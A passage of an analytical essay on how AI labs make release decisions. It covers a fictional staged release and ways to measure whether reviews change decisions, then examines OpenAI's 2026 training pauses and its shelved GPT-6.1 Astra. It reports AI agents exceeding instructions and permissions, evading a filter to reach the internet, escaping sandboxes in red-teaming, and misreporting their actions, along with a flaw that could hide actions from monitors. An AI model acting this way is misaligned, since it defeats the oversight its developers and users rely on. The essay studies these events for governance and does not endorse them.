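Colleagues usually know less about a dismissal than the people involved, but they still have to decide whether to speak up, and even a small risk of retaliation can deter them. If an engineer's job and unvested shares are worth $2 million to her, and she now thinks a strong objection would raise her chance of dismissal by two percentage points, objecting has an expected cost to her of $40,000. She would bear that cost alone, while the benefits of a safer release would be spread across many people. She would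 make the same calculation even if OpenAI's reasons for the dismissal were entirely sound, because she can't see them.

Vague reasons for a dismissal make the problem worse. Employees who know exactly which rule a colleague broke can obey it and keep objecting, but if they know only that the case involved contact with outsiders, they may avoid all such contact. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, so his account is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. OpenAI could find out more by comparing how many objections its staff submitted in the months before and after the dismissals.

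OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish personnel files. Mowshowitz thinks that speech at the company will suffer whatever the true cause, and argues that OpenAI must convince its staff that safety advocacy played no part. OpenAI could ask an arbitrator acceptable to both sides to read the files and publish only whether the stated reasons were real and whether the company had applied the same standard to others.

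The researchers' letter also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organizations. The agreement with Apollo contains one, which requires OpenAI to be included in any conversation with an unapproved employee. This rule is unlikely to reassure somebody who wants to tell Apollo that OpenAI's managers are wrong.

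## Applying the practices to an AI release decision and measuring their effect

An employee's objection, a forecast, a red team's report or an outside review can change a release only if it arrives before the plan is final. A lab that wants to use several of these practices therefore has to schedule each one. The example below follows one release from twelve weeks before launch to ninety days after it. The lab, its staff and all the figures are fictional.

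### A fictional release

A lab with 400 employees has built an AI agent that can work in customers' email, files and accounts for hours at a time. The product team wants to give it to all 20,000 business customers on the same day. The chief executive, who owns shares, will decide. A safety committee of three board members without shares sets the conditions for delay, and the board's secretary stores every record where nobody can edit it.

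| Weeks before launch | Step | Result | Chief executive's recorded plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Twelve employees forecast the chance of a serious incident | Median of 8% | All customers on launch day (85% sure) |
| 11 | A finance analyst looks up similar releases | 2 of 9 had a serious incident, and the median forecast rises to 14% | All customers on launch day (75% sure) |
| 7 to 4 | A red team attacks the draft safety case | The agent exceeds its instructions in 9 of 200 long tasks | 300 customers on launch day, and the rest six weeks later if a new test goes well |
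| 3 | An outside reviewer reports | Four recommendations | Same plan, plus a human check every four hours |
| 2 | Five people discuss the draft decision | Four support it and one prefers a longer delay | Same plan, now final |

Twelve weeks before launch, the chief executive reads the early safety results before the revenue forecast, lists the weaknesses of the case for release, and writes down the current plan. On the same day, before the main tests begin, the committee sets two limits. The lab will start with no more than 300 customers if the median forecast of a serious incident within 90 days is above 15 percent, or if the agent exceeds its instructions in more than 2 percent of any set of test tasks. Loosening a limit takes 90 days' notice, so neither can be loosened before the planned launch.

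Six of the forecasters belong to the product team, and their median forecast is 5 percent. The other six work in security, support, incident response and law, and their median is 13.5 percent. One security engineer forecasts 40 percent. She explains that nearly all the planned test tasks take about 20 minutes, but customers will leave the agent running for an afternoon.

**Eleven weeks before launch,** the analyst gathers every earlier release that gave a model new permissions, following a rule the committee approved before anyone looked at the outcomes. Two of the nine releases (22 percent) led to a serious incident. After seeing this, the forecasters raise their median to 14 percent, just below the limit. The chief executive becomes less confident but keeps the plan.

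**Seven to four weeks before launch**, the red team reports to the committee and raises seven objections. Six lead to explanations or small corrections. The seventh is based on the engineer's point about short tasks. In the original tests, the agent exceeded its instructions in 1 of 200 tasks. The owner of the safety case now runs 200 tasks of at least four hours each, and the agent exceeds its instructions in 9 of them (4.5 percent).

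The observed rate of 4.5 percent is above the 2 percent limit, and this changes the decision. With 200 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent, but the limit applies to the observed rate, so nobody has to argue about the statistics. Without a limit, the chief executive could have reasoned that 4.5 percent is low and that most of the nine cases were harmless, such as an extra email to a colleague. That might have been right, but the committee chose 2 percent before anyone knew whether the result would be above or below it.

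**Three and two weeks before launch.** The committee picked the outside reviewer from a list of four qualified organizations and paid it in advance. The reviewer repeats a random fifth of the tests, reads the draft decision and recommends four changes. The chief executive accepts three, including the human check, but rejects the fourth, which was to withhold the agent from the first 300 customers until the lab has retrained it. The written reason is that these customers have agreed to supervise the agent closely and may find faults that the tests missed. The five-person group, which includes one member chosen because he privately preferred a longer delay, then discusses the plan. The chief executive answers the remaining objections, including one raised through the lab's protected channel, and signs.

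**After launch.** The original forecast assumed a release to everyone, so the lab can't fairly score it against a release to 300 customers. The forecasters had therefore given a new median of 6 percent for the final plan. Six weeks after launch, the retrained agent exceeds its instructions in 2 of 500 long tasks, and the lab releases it to all customers. Testing again after launch is consistent with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment as typical.

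By day 90 there has been no serious incident. The new forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.0036, but one release without a serious incident is little evidence of its accuracy. Nobody can know whether a full release would have gone wrong. The delay cost about $6 million in sales, and the lab records that too, because it would overvalue its reviews if it counted only the harm they may have prevented.

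### A version for a small lab

A lab of 15 people may have no board committee and no money for an outside reviewer. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, starts with preliminary, low-cost tests of the model. A small lab can take the same approach to its decisions:

1. The founder emails the release plan to an adviser who owns no shares, and names one result that would delay it (half an hour).
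2. Four colleagues each send the adviser a private forecast (one hour in total).
3. One of them looks up what happened after every earlier release (two hours).
4. The colleague with the highest forecast of trouble writes the case against the release (four hours). If all the forecasts are similar, somebody does this as a devil's advocate.
5. The founder answers each objection in writing and records the final plan (one hour).
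6. Ninety days after launch, the adviser compares the forecasts with what happened and sends everyone the result (one hour).

This takes less than ten hours of work per release. Its main weakness is that the adviser has no power over the founder, but the adviser will at least have a dated copy of the original plan.

A lab that can afford more could add practices in this order:

1. Dated plans and forecasts, with a stopping condition. They cost almost nothing, and without them the lab can't tell whether any other practice works.
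2. Past cases. Most of the work is finding the records, and later releases can reuse them.
3. People who really disagree, and a duty to answer them in writing.
4. A protected channel for objections, with an appeal to somebody outside the company.
5. A decision red team with time to run new tests.
6. An outside reviewer who sees the draft decision.

The practices are ordered mostly by cost, not effectiveness, because researchers have rarely tested them against one another. A lab whose model could cause mass casualties should bring in an outside reviewer much earlier than this order suggests, because everyone on the lab's red team has an interest in the company's success.

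### Measuring whether decisions change

The chief executive of the fictional lab wrote down the plan after every step, so the lab can identify the step at which the plan changed. If the lab had recorded only the first and last plans, the outside reviewer could have taken credit for a limited release that the chief executive had already chosen.

Even the full record doesn't show exactly how much each practice contributed. The engineer explained the problem, the red team pursued it, the new test measured it, and the limit required a smaller launch given the result. Without any one of these, the original plan might have stayed in place. The lab should record such a change once and list all four contributions, because counting it four times would make the whole programme look four times as effective.

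#### What to count

Over a year, the lab can count three kinds of change:

- **Dates.** The release moves by at least a week.
- **Conditions.** The lab adds or removes a requirement that somebody can check, such as a limit on the number of customers.
- **Refusals.** The lab doesn't release the product in the form that the team proposed.

Changes toward a faster release also count, since a review can correct needless caution. Someone outside the release teams should do the counting, using definitions the lab wrote down beforehand.

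Like planners who expect an uplift, an executive who expects a review to add a month could propose an earlier date than necessary. This is a likely explanation if the first plans become more aggressive every year while the final ones stay the same. Reviewers whose budget depends on the number of changes could demand trivial conditions to raise it. A high number also doesn't show that the changes were improvements. To judge that, the lab needs the later record of incidents, delays and costs.

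Cost per changed decision is another useful figure. If a red team costs $50,000 per release and changes one release decision in ten, each change costs about $500,000. That could be well worth paying for a model used by millions of people, but not for a new colour scheme in an app.

#### Varying the practice

To learn how many plans would have changed without a red team, the lab could group its releases by size and risk, then decide by coin toss which releases in each group get one. Every release would still have forecasts and a written plan. The lab should give all of its most dangerous releases a red team, but it could vary a detail for those, such as whether the chief executive sees the past cases before or after the red team's report.

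Companies sometimes look at financial returns instead. In *The case for behavioral strategy* (2010), Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony report a McKinsey survey of managers about 1,048 major business decisions. Moving from the bottom to the top quarter for the quality of the decision process was associated with a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher. Process, which included discussing contrary views, mattered about six times as much as the amount of analysis.

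These are correlations, and the managers described decisions whose results they often already knew. A manager whose investment succeeded may remember a more careful discussion than took place. Well-run companies may have better meetings and better products. McKinsey sells advice on how to make decisions, so it benefits from the finding. The survey is a reason to test these practices, but 6.9 points isn't a reliable estimate of what a lab would gain.

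#### Too few decisions

Most labs make too few major decisions to learn quickly whether a practice works. Suppose a practice changes one decision in ten, and a lab makes 12 a year. The lab would have about a 28 percent chance (0.9 to the power 12) of seeing no changed decisions in a year, even though the practice works. Over two years the chance falls to 8 percent, and it takes 29 decisions to bring it below 5 percent.

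A year in which a practice changes no decisions is weak evidence against it. If it changed none of 12 decisions, it could still be changing up to about 22 percent of decisions in the long run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

A lab can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a useless practice. If one plan in ten changes anyway because of late engineering work or a rival's announcement, the lab will still see at least one change in 72 percent of years, and somebody will probably attribute it to the practice.

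Assigning red teams by coin toss solves that problem but requires many more decisions. Suppose 10 percent of plans change without a red team and 20 percent change with one. The lab would need about 200 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 12 decisions a year, that would take 33 years. Several labs could pool their results, or one lab could include hundreds of smaller decisions, such as whether to give a model access to a new tool. Results from smaller decisions might not carry over to major releases, where executives have more at stake.

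In the meantime, a lab can measure something that happens more often, such as whether its red team notices faults in draft safety cases. It could plant known faults in the drafts and remove them before the final decision. If the red team finds 6 of 20, the lab knows within a year or two that its reviewers missed most of the planted faults. This measures only whether reviewers notice faults, but they can't change a decision because of a fault they missed.

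### OpenAI's pauses and the release it shelved

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most advanced models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and its published statements allow a partial version of the same test. Nobody can use them to estimate how often its reviews change decisions, because a company tends to announce a pause but not the reviews that did not change its plans.

| Decision | What came shortly before | Rule that already existed |
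|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in | An incident that harmed another company | A general promise to slow down or stop |
| Pause on 7 August in work on the model Astra that lacked strict security | Internal tests of hacking ability | A written threshold for "Critical" ability |
| Pause in September in training and tool use | An agent in training reached the internet | A rule for responding to alerts |
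| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | Internal safety tests | A bar for release that OpenAI has not published in detail |

#### The August pauses

The pause of 7 August is the clearest case of combining a rule set in advance with a test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, describes levels of dangerous ability. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right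 safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI acted on an uncertain result instead of waiting for proof. This makes motivated reasoning harder, because an ambiguous test then counts against going ahead. But the company wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the result itself. It had discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks earlier, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have read the same results as strictly in June. Calling a model dangerously capable can also be good publicity, so the announcement wasn't purely against OpenAI's interest.

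The two-week training pause was more a response to the break-in itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Right after the break-in, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In a later statement, OpenAI described the training pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough.

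That commitment specifies no test result that would trigger a pause, so it's hard to say that it required this one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies its risk process to released models, and only in some cases to models used internally. The break-in exposed a danger during testing, where the rules were weaker. OpenAI was also under public pressure because the victim was another company, and we can't tell from its statements how much that pressure contributed to the pause.

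OpenAI reports that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the monitoring it added uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. The restart is harder to assess. OpenAI says its largest training run resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place, but the company set those requirements after the incident and decided for itself when it had met them.

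#### The September pause

One of the August changes was a new stopping condition. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert had the highest priority, the response took far longer than the new rule allows. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the alert's priority and what staff did between the alert and the shutdown.

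OpenAI also found that a premise of its safety case was false. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

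This time OpenAI stated its conditions for restarting before it restarted, which it had not clearly done in August. In the extra red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these flaws before training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in that title start from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run, so the wider pause was shorter.

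However, "more red-teaming" does not specify what result would be good enough. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open how hard a route must be to exploit before it is acceptable. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outside findings may well have improved OpenAI's security, but the company restarted training without waiting for an outsider to confirm the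 repairs.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. If OpenAI turns the documentation requirement into a rule that names who approves the documents, outsiders will be able to judge its next pause against a rule written in advance.

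#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a refusal. The company had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and did not accurately report its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

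Test results were clearly part of the reason OpenAI scrapped the launch, but it's less clear whether a rule set beforehand was. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report didn't name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had also improved in being less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities, which sounds more like a judgment than a fixed limit. OpenAI may have set a limit internally, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so before the results came in.

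How a model compares with its predecessor also depends on the choice of tests. On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In one internal test, it never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56 percent of the time. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. Both results can be right because the two tests measured different things.

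Public pressure may also have contributed. The news came days after OpenAI had announced its September pause, and in the same month that its chief executive had backed calls for a slower pace. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to go ahead, because its annual developer conference was the next day and would have been a good place to promote a new model. OpenAI deserves credit for not going ahead, whatever its mix of motives.

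OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The earlier release had been planned for October, so customers got a new version two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on the intended day. If GPT-6.2 did much better on the two evaluations that its predecessor had failed, the tests improved what customers received, but if it did only slightly better, competition may have led OpenAI to lower the passing threshold. Publishing both models' scores, the threshold and the date OpenAI set it would show which explanation is right.

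Anthropic's delay of its next training run raises a similar question, although Amodei emphasized that no safety incident had caused it. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). METR's embedded team could check that judgment if Anthropic gave it the planned dates and a list of the security measures that must be working before training starts.
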